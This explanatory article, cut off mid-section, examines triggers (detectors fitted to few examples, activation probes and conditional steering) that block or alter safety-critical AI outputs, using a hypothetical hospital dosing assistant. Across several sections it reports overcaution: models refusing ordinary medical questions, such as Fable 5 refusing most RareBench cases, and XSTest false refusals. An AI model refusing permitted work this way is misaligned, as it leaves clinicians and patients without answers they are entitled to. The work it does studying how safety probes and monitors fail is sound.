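# Validating triggers trained on few examples before they control safety-critical outputs

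## What a trigger is and what can go wrong with it

In an AI system, a trigger is a detector joined to an action. The detector scores each input, and when the score passes a threshold, the system blocks, replaces or changes an output. AI companies use triggers to keep chatbots from helping with cyberattacks or the design of pathogens. Twenty years ago, hospitals had a simpler kind in their prescribing software, a fixed rule that held up an order when it matched two drugs that interact badly.

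Developers train some detectors on a few dozen examples rather than many thousands, usually because the dangerous event is rare or because they need a safeguard before they can collect more. Such a detector may do well on cases that resemble its examples and badly on others. That is tolerable while a person reads its warnings and decides what to do, but more serious once the detector can trigger a change to a medical answer or a cockpit display by itself.

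In an invented example, a hospital's medication assistant uses a language model to answer dosing questions from doctors and nurses. The developers worry about dangerous requests, such as a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, and have fitted a detector to 40 examples of them. When the detector's score passes the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with a refusal.

### Input, score, threshold, action

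The input is everything the detector reads, which can include more than the user expects. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains on a help page that its automated checks cover files, memory and web search results as well as the user's latest message, so text the user never typed can set them off. If the medication assistant's detector also reads the patient's chart, an old discharge letter about an overdose could make the assistant refuse a nurse's question about paracetamol.

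*Aletheia* (2026) describes a clinical assistant for clinics with few resources, in which ordinary code screens the clinician's words before the language model receives any prompt. The screen refuses dosing requests, which it detects by looking for both a word that marks a request and a word that marks a hazard. If it looked only for the hazard word, it would also reject patient history, such as a note that someone received 500 mg of an antibiotic that morning.

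An activation probe works from the inside. It is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini model. The probes are cheap to run because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Their trigger fires when

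σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Here X stands for the activations, f for the function the probe has learned, and b for a learned constant. σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. When the score exceeds τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue.

The threshold is a separate part of the trigger, and it can fail even when the probe still ranks prompts well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes and thresholds that developers leave in place after updating a model. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the share of harmless prompts above the threshold shifted. Checking only the ranking would have missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on a set of harmless prompts brought the share of harmless prompts above it back, on average,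 to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

The last part of a trigger is the action it sets off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the same flag had two different effects. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered flagged prompts. In the API for outside developers, the flag produced a refusal unless the developer had switched on a fallback. The action can also change the model's internal activations, as in conditional activation steering, which pushes them towards refusal when the input matches a condition. The harm from an error differs across these cases even when the detector's measured error rate is the same.

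### False firings, misses, and why "off" is not always safe

A trigger can fire when it shouldn't, which is a false firing, or fail to fire when it should, which is a miss. The medication assistant's trigger misses if a doctor asks about a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms and the model's answer goes through. It fires falsely if a palliative-care doctor asks about a large morphine dose for a patient who has taken opioids for months and the assistant refuses to answer.

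Designers tend to fear a miss more than an unnecessary refusal, with some reason. *Aletheia*'s developers regard a wrong dose for a newborn as the most harmful output their system could produce. But a refusal can also harm a patient who needs a drug.

A randomised trial at two Philadelphia medical centres in 2006 and 2007 showed this with real patients. When a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software put up a near-total block. The prescriber could not continue without calling the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. But after six months the university's review board halted the trial because four patients had suffered delays in treatment, two waiting for warfarin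 and two for the antibiotic, Penn Medicine reports.

Whether those four firings were false depends on what "should act" means. The rule had matched exactly the pair of drugs it was written for, so the software made no error if "should act" means "both drugs are on order". If it means "this patient is better off without the pair", the software made at least four errors. The definition of an error has to come from the clinical purpose, and someone has to write it down before anyone counts errors.

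False firings can also be very common. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put medical exam questions to Fable 5 through the programming interface. The model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which is modelled on the US licensing exam, and 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which asks for rare diagnoses based on lists of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of any text set. Much of the refused material was ordinary anatomy, pharmacology and inherited metabolic disease. The questions were not especially hard either, since the three other models all correctly answered the same 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

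The study cannot show that a trigger caused all this, since Okonkwo and colleagues could not see the system's internals. But they tested the model in July, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, says the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while still refining the classifier. By that account, the early false firings were partly a tradeoff Anthropic chose to make. Models from other developers have largely avoided such refusals. When *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

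### The measures of error

Sensitivity is the share of target cases on which the trigger fires, such as the share of dangerous dosing requests that it stops. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Changing the threshold raises or lowers both rates together, so it is easy to make either one look good on its own.

A doctor looking at a refusal wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the trigger's positive predictive value, the share of its firings that are right, and it depends on how common the target cases are. On a ward where almost every question is harmless, a trigger with a low false positive rate can still be wrong most of the times it fires, because false alarms from the many harmless questions can outnumber correct firings on the few dangerous ones. Moving the same, unchanged trigger to a unit that handles more dangerous requests raises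 its positive predictive value.

Each of these figures applies to a particular set of cases, so Kramár and colleagues keep several false positive rates separate, including one for everyday prompts unrelated to hacking and one for "hard negatives", harmless prompts that look like attacks. Hard negatives are common in medicine. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, includes safe questions that contain alarming words, such as questions about opioids in palliative care or the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. Averages can also hide differences between languages. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, but 0% in English and 2% in Zulu.

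Inputs are out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the ones developers used to fit or test the detector. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones. Suppose all 40 examples for the medication assistant's trigger came from adult wards, and the hospital then starts using the assistant in its neonatal unit, where normal doses are tiny and depend on weight. The error rates measured on adult wards may be of very little use to the neonatal staff.

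### How much the trigger may do

How much an error matters depends on the trigger's authority. At the lowest level, the trigger only logs. The medication assistant records that it would have refused, and the doctor sees the model's answer as usual. A false firing then takes up some storage and somebody's reading time.

One level up, the trigger advises a person. The doctor sees the answer with a warning, which they may ignore. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. Many gave sensible reasons, such as wanting to repeat the measurement first. In a system like this, the doctor can dismiss false firings, but misses are harder to correct. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, warns of automation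 bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, which includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. Doctors used to warnings may take silence for approval, and urgency makes this worse.

A trigger at the third level holds the output until someone else has checked it. The Philadelphia block worked this way, with the pharmacist as the second check. It shows that a check by a competent person can still cause harm through delay.

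At the top level, the trigger changes the output without a person's involvement. The medication assistant, as built, is at this level because the refusal replaces the answer before anyone has seen either. A button that shows the doctor the withheld answer would move the design down towards the advisory level, provided the button works quickly and the doctor knows it is there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar distinctions in its *Concept Paper*, which gives guidance on machine learning. At Level 1, the user makes the decisions and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may act automatically, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a human monitoring from a distance or no human at all. These levels describe whole systems, so they match triggers only roughly, but the link between authority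 and evidence still applies. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk.

### Verification, validation, certification, audit

Verification checks that a trigger meets its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for the intended use. EASA treats them as separate objectives, and a trigger can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the medication assistant's requirements include refusing every request for morphine above a certain dose. Testers send a thousand such requests and the assistant refuses them all, so verification succeeds. But validation fails because some palliative-care patients need more than that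 dose, and testing another thousand such requests would not reveal the problem.

The word "validation" causes confusion because machine-learning researchers use it differently from aviation engineers. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds on a "validation" set and then report errors on a separate test set. In aviation's vocabulary, choosing the threshold is part of building the trigger, and it doesn't establish whether the right trigger was specified.

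*Aletheia* argues that a refusal written in code is deterministic, testable and auditable, and stays the same when the underlying model is replaced. On 21 held-out test questions, its screen correctly refused nine and passed twelve. The sample is small, but the argument is sound as far as verification goes. The quality of the code has no bearing on validation, which here means determining whether a rural clinic is better off with an assistant that refuses all general dosing questions.

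Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets the rules that apply to it. An audit is an examination of the evidence or the running system, usually by someone other than the developer. An auditor can find faults without having the power to permit or forbid a product. Audit findings also depend on what the auditor looks for. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, point out that audits of medical language models look for unsafe answers and overlook harmless questions that got no answer. Such an audit would count the medication assistant's misses but none of its false firings.

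### Which triggers the law covers

No aviation or medical-device rule deals specifically with triggers trained on few examples. The law covers them as part of the product that contains them, based on the use the maker intends for that product.

In the United States, software intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease is a medical device unless it meets all four conditions of an exemption in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Briefly:

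- The software does not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

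FDA adds that software which gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, and that time-critical uses fail the fourth condition because the professional has no time to review anything. In the agency's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. So are a sepsis alarm and a calculator that gives a diabetic patient an insulin dose.

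The medication assistant talks to professionals, which helps its case for exemption, but its trigger weakens that case. A refusal without an explanation gives the doctor no basis to review, and a score computed from activations is hard to explain in the plain language that FDA recommends. Still, none of the 32 device functions on FDA's list withholds an answer, and the guidance is not binding, so a developer would do well to ask the agency whether the assistant is a device. If it is, its maker is responsible for the trigger as part of the device. A biology filter on a general-purpose chatbot is meant to prevent misuse and treats nobody, so its developer can use device rules only as a model.

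Aviation law covers a trigger in an aircraft system or an air traffic control tool, but not one in a hospital's assistant. Even within aviation, most of the AI-specific material is still guidance or proposal. According to EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0*, the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a particular project. For now, it will not accept machine-learning parts at the assurance levels reserved for the most severe failures. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. The next issue of the concept paper, which extends to Level 3, was open for comment until August 2026.

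EASA's guidance also separates the learned model in a trigger from the ordinary software before and after it, and developers in other fields can do the same. In the medication assistant, the detector trained on 40 examples would need what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned work of showing that a trained model meets its requirements and performs well on new data. The code that compares the detector's score with the threshold and displays the refusal would need only conventional software checks.

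## How a detector is fitted to a few examples

The developers fit the medication assistant's detector to two lists of dosing requests. The positive examples are the 40 dangerous requests, and the negative examples are harmless ones, which the hospital can collect by the thousand from ordinary use. Without changing the language model, the developers run every request through it, record its activations, and look for a direction in them that separates the two lists.

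### From a list of requests to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

The developers have to choose a layer to read. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer of six models for six concepts, including sarcasm. The probes classified 81.85% of test examples correctly on average across all layers, and 86.64% at the layer that had done best on a separate validation set. Choosing the layer this way improved accuracy by nearly five points over the average, but it requires labelled validation examples, and a developer with 40 positives has few to set aside.

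A request of 30 tokens yields 30 vectors at the chosen layer, but a simple detector takes only one, so the developers pool them. They can average the vectors, take the largest value in each dimension, keep only the last token's vector, or compute a weighted average. In a dosing request, a single digit may be what makes the request dangerous, and averaging over 30 tokens dilutes its effect. The last token's vector can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

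Call the pooled vector h. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means:

r = (mean of h over the positives) − (mean of h over the negatives)

The detector scores a new request by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in r and adding up the products, written r · h. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two lists, so the detector assigns each request to the list whose average is nearer to the request's score.

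Logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b such that σ(w · h + b) estimates the probability that a request is dangerous, where σ is the same function as in the Gemini probes. The fit minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here n is the number of examples, and yᵢ is +1 for a dangerous request and −1 for a harmless one. The first part is large when examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary and shrinks towards zero as they move further onto the right side. The second part is the ridge penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the calculation has no finite answer when a boundary separates the two lists perfectly, because doubling that boundary's w and b always lowers the first part.

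Gao and colleagues tune λ on validation examples. At the best layer, their probes were on average 3.96 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means. But when they dropped a random fifth of the data and fitted again, the difference-of-means direction changed less, on average across layers. That makes the difference of means a reasonable choice when there are no validation examples for tuning.

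### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete trigger from two such directions. A condition vector c is the detector, and a behaviour vector v makes the model refuse when the system adds it to the activations.

To fit the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. At each layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, centred the results on their mean, and took the direction along which the examples varied most, which is the first principal component. The score of a new prompt is the cosine between its activations h and the part of h that lies along c. This works out as

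s = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The score is 1 when h lies exactly along c and 0 when the two are at right angles. In practice Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a squashing function, tanh, before taking the cosine. When the score meets the condition, the system changes the activations at a chosen set of layers to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the push. The system checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and then adds v for every token of the answer. The behaviour vector came from 100 Alpaca instructions, which Lee and colleagues combined with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me").

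A program then chooses which layer to check, where to put the threshold, and whether to fire above or below it. It tries combinations over the first half of the layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) on the training examples. The chosen settings differ widely between models. On Zephyr Beta the trigger fires when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558, and on Hermes 2 Pro when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. A "below" rule deserves some suspicion because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so a prompt unlike anything in the training set could satisfy the Hermes rule.

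Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and on 500 new, harmless Alpaca instructions. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Behaviour vector always on | Behaviour vector on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
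| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

The condition keeps most of the wanted refusals and removes nearly all of the needless ones. Zephyr had the worst result on harmless prompts, with refusals rising from 1 to 34 out of 500.

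However, the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. A language model had written the 4,050 harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. That is enough for nine variations on each of the 450 harmful test prompts, which is probably how the training set was made. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca. The refusal counts may also understate how often the condition fired wrongly. On Danube 3, the behaviour vector caused refusals on only 46% of harmless prompts even when it was always on, so the condition could have fired on about twice as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

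Tests on other kinds of prompts went worse. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ran conditional steering on three models to compare it with their own method. It did little damage on safe questions that sound unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from answering 92.4% of them to 90.0%. But accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to zero on all three models, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to the condition classifying maths problems as malicious. The developers of conditional steering might have tuned it better, but a test made only of safe questions that sound unsafe would have missed this failure.

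*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested conditional steering on harmless prompts written to share the wording or structure of a harmful one. Llama 3.1 8B answered 97.1% of these prompts without steering and 70.8% with conditional steering, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues report that their method's performance levels off quickly as they add training examples, but they had a hundred times as many positive examples as the medication assistant's developers.

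### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose the developers fit a boundary to only 40 requests, 20 dangerous and 20 harmless, and it sorts all 40 correctly. If they had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, they could still have fitted a boundary that matched all 40 labels.

Each request is a point hᵢ in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Weights w separate the points if w · hᵢ = 1 for every request labeled "dangerous" and w · hᵢ = −1 for every request labeled "harmless". This gives 40 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If no hᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, so a flat boundary can match any of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways to label the 40 requests.

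Collecting more harmless requests doesn't remove the problem until the set is very large. Counting the constant b, the boundary has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can match any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. A set of 40 dangerous and 4,000 harmless requests is still within that limit. Even with 8,194 points labelled by coin toss, there is a 50% chance that a boundary can separate them perfectly.

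The difference of means has much less freedom than logistic regression, but it also fits noise. If we compute r from 40 vectors of 4,096 standard normal random numbers, with 20 labeled dangerous and 20 harmless at random, each "dangerous" vector is included in one of the means used to compute r. Its dot product with itself therefore adds 4,096/20, or about 205, to its score, while the other 39 vectors add noise with a standard deviation of about 20. The "harmless" vectors score near −205 for the same reason. A threshold at zero sorts all 40 correctly, with a margin of about ten standard deviations. But new random vectors score around zero, with a standard deviation of about 20, so the detector does no better than chance on them.

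Real activations have more structure than random numbers and can lie along far fewer than 4,096 independent directions, so a flat boundary may fail to match some labellings of a large real dataset. Near-perfect separation is still common, as Gao and colleagues found, and they use the ridge penalty for that reason. A detector that separates its training examples perfectly may be excellent or useless, so the developers need to test it on examples they didn't use to train it or to choose its layer, pooling method or threshold. If they hold back ten of their 40 dangerous requests, they have 30 for training and only ten for testing.

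### Training with a handful of positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied what a developer can do with very few positive examples and plenty of negative ones. One task was to recognise spam in emails from the company Enron, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a test whose prompts press the model to contradict the answer it gives to a neutral question. For each task, they compared two training sets with the same positives. The balanced set had as many negatives as positives, while the imbalanced set had 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives for the spam task and 340 honest answers for the dishonesty task.

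Tyagi and Heimersheim report two measures, AUC and recall. AUC, which other papers call AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and doesn't show performance at any particular one. Recall is another word for sensitivity, and they measure it at the threshold where 1% of the negatives set off the probe.

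With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093 on Enron spam. On MASK, they raised AUC by 0.055 and recall by 0.034. All four figures are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUC. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUC gains fell to 0.000 on Enron spam and 0.007 on MASK.

The arithmetic of the difference of means suggests why. If both classes vary about equally, the random error in r has a variance proportional to 1/P + 1/N, where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the sum is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.2, and adding more ordinary emails can't take it below 0.2 because the five spam emails contribute that much on their own. With 100 of each, the sum is only 0.02, so halving it makes little difference.

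A probe trained on 5 spam emails and 1,750 others could reach 99.7% accuracy by never flagging anything. To counter this imbalance, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class more weight when they fitted their linear probes.

The advantage of extra negatives carried over poorly from emails to text messages. When the email probes were tested on spam texts, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 for probes with 1 to 10 positives. With 50 to 150 positives, AUC fell by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. The first result matters for triggers because a trigger that rarely interrupts harmless requests has to work at a strict threshold, and there the probe caught less spam even though its overall ranking improved slightly.

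The paper's title claims more than its experiments measured. "Reliable" suggests that the probes met an absolute standard, such as a sensitivity a hospital could accept. The main experiment compared two ways of training and found that one was better on average when positives were scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim are more careful in their discussion, where they call the results an encouraging sign and note that spam is a fairly simple concept for a modern language model.

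Some of their choices also make the results hard to transfer to a working trigger. They used no separate validation set for the main results because they reasoned that a developer with only a handful of positive examples couldn't spare any for one. That is realistic, but such a developer also wouldn't know which five types of probe would work best, or where the 1% threshold would fall on new data.

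They also kept only the cases that the language model had judged correctly. This makes sense for a study of honesty, since a probe can hardly detect a lie about something the model gets wrong. For the medication assistant, the same filter would remove every overdose request that the model fails to recognise as dangerous, and those are among the requests where a safeguard matters most.

### Synthetic examples and the kinds they cover

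A developer with too few positive examples can ask a language model to write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini produce new spam from sets of 1 to 10 real emails. For the five best probes, doubling the set with these emails raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when the starting set was very small. This is probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other.

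Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used only synthetic conversations to train probes that read the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The study covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote up to 590 training conversations for each concept, half of them positive examples. Checkervarty then tested the probes on 14 sets of conversations from other sources.

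Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the high-stakes probes' AUROC by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on which model had written the data. AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.055 for the harmful-reply probes and by 0.076 to 0.208 for the instruction probes, where the largest drop was from 0.932 to 0.724. The language models that wrote this data had been given a description of the test conversations. When they wrote without it, the instruction probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71, even with 590 training conversations.

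The instruction probes needed more data mainly because training on one kind of conversation prepared them less well for other kinds. Checkervarty calculated how many samples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. When all the samples were of the same kind as the test conversations, the median was between 7 and 11 for every concept. With a mixture of kinds, the median was 22 for high-stakes probes and 164 for instruction probes. A high-stakes probe trained on only one kind scored 0.98 AUROC on the generated samples of the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for an instruction probe.

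For the medication assistant, this makes the variety of the 40 dangerous requests at least as important as their number. A misplaced decimal point, a confusion of milligrams with micrograms, and a daily dose given every hour are all overdoses, but examples of one may not help the detector find another. Checkervarty gives a rough rule for how much this adds to the data a probe needs:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

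K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. R is how many times as large a mixed set must be as a set of a single kind. If the assistant has to catch five kinds of overdose, R is about 1.2 when T is 0.98 and 2.6 when T is 0.80. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. It predicts only the halfway point of the improvement, and a probe at that point may be far from good enough to act on its own.

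In addition to the 80 conversations, these probes used a separate labelled development set for each task, drawn from the same sources as the tests. Checkervarty checked the probe on this set to decide when to stop each training run. The sets held 290 conversations for harmful replies, 404 for instruction following and 1,908 for high-stakes situations. A hospital with 40 dangerous requests in total doesn't have enough data to build a comparable development set.

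Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated conversations of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more conversations were added.

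## Why such a detector fires falsely on unfamiliar inputs

The medication assistant's detector fires falsely when something harmless pushes a request's score above the threshold. Many things can do this, because 40 examples determine the direction the detector uses but not which property of the requests that direction measures.

### Features that came along with the examples

Suppose the hospital took its 40 dangerous requests from incident reports, and 36 of them contain the word "urgent". Its harmless requests come from ordinary use, where 2% contain the word. If the word adds a vector u to a request's pooled activations, the difference of means includes

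(0.90 − 0.02)u = 0.88u

A harmless request containing "urgent" then scores about 0.88‖u‖² higher than the same request without it, if u is unrelated to the other differences between the lists. Testing on held-back requests from the same incident reports would not reveal the fault, because the word also helps the detector on those requests.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for this fault in probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the datasets used in training. On new datasets, they missed most of the malicious prompts in the standard AdvBench collection, catching 0.4% to 43.4%, and still wrongly flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the harmless instructions in Dolly.

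To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the prompts to break the malicious prompts' pattern, the probes flagged at most 17.3%. The probes' harmless training examples came from Alpaca, which a language model also wrote, so some of this drop may have come from the rewording moving the prompts towards Alpaca's style. Either way, the probes responded more to form than to danger. A simple classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

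*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar error in probes meant to grade language learners' proficiency. The probes tended to rely on a text's language and topic, and their performance dropped by 37.9% on new collections of texts.

Developers can remove some of these features if they know about them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) set out to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They used GPT-4o to write training examples, but its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a word-counting classifier to discard examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

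The resulting probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. On six test sets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations between doctors and patients, they reached an average AUROC above 0.91. This is much better than Wang and colleagues' result, which suggests that careful training data matters a great deal. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model in the same role. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models could work as the only monitor where false positives directly affect users. These figures are somewhat favourable because McKenzie and colleagues had removed test cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

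Some word cues also remained after the filtering. In one message, the writer had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. The probe classified this message as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed.

Such shortcuts may not explain the whole loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC (out of 100) when the test dataset was left out of training. Dataset-specific features did not explain that gap. In their own experiments, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUC on datasets left out of training by up to about four points. Asking for a label of "A" or "B" worked about as well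 as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain came mostly from asking the model to classify the message at all.

The features that help a deception probe work in a new domain are hard to isolate in advance. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe restricted to 8 to 15 principal components of its training data nearly matched a probe trained on the new domain, so the original data contained enough information. But the search for those components used labelled examples from the new domain, which a developer does not have for an input nobody anticipated.

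### Alarming words in harmless requests

Language models trained to refuse unsafe requests make the same mistake, even with no separate detector. *XSTest* (2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A Mistral model fully refused only 0.8%, but adding a system prompt with safety instructions raised that to 9.6%.

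*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes false refusals to the harmless wording that remains when the explicitly harmful words are removed from a harmful training example. Models learn to associate this wording with refusal. In the models' activations, harmless queries that they refused lay closer to this wording than harmless queries that they answered.

Separate probes can be worse at recognizing harmful prompts than the models they read. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. When they asked three language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets correctly. Those datasets held plainly harmful or ordinary prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have judged the XSTest prompts. It does suggest that a probe can fail to use information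 that the model has.

Cao, Yang and Zhao showed in *SCANS* that a trigger fitted to 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions can also reduce false refusals. They computed a refusal vector by taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations. To decide whether to add or subtract this vector, their system appends a willing reply such as "Sure" to the user's question and measures how the activations change. If the change resembles the average change for harmful questions, the system adds the vector. Otherwise it subtracts the vector, making a refusal less likely.

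Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 58% to 9.2%. On OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions with harmful-sounding words, it fell from 53.7% to 0.3%. But the model also refused fewer of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 100% to 93.5%.

Newer models falsely refuse less often on most tests, but they still do so in medical work. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mainly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. The medication assistant is meant to handle these subjects and serve these users. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave harmless instructions to 72 models. The average refusal rate was 11.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were no better, as a group, at avoiding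 harmful ones (rank correlation −0.10, indistinguishable from zero), so needless refusals are not simply a side effect of making a model safe.

Alarming words don't explain every false refusal either. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, the model refused nearly all rare-disease cases that involved inherited metabolic disorders, but answered adult autoimmune cases much more often. On a set of pathology images, a manual search of the refused questions found no pattern in their content.

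### Harmless cases missing from training

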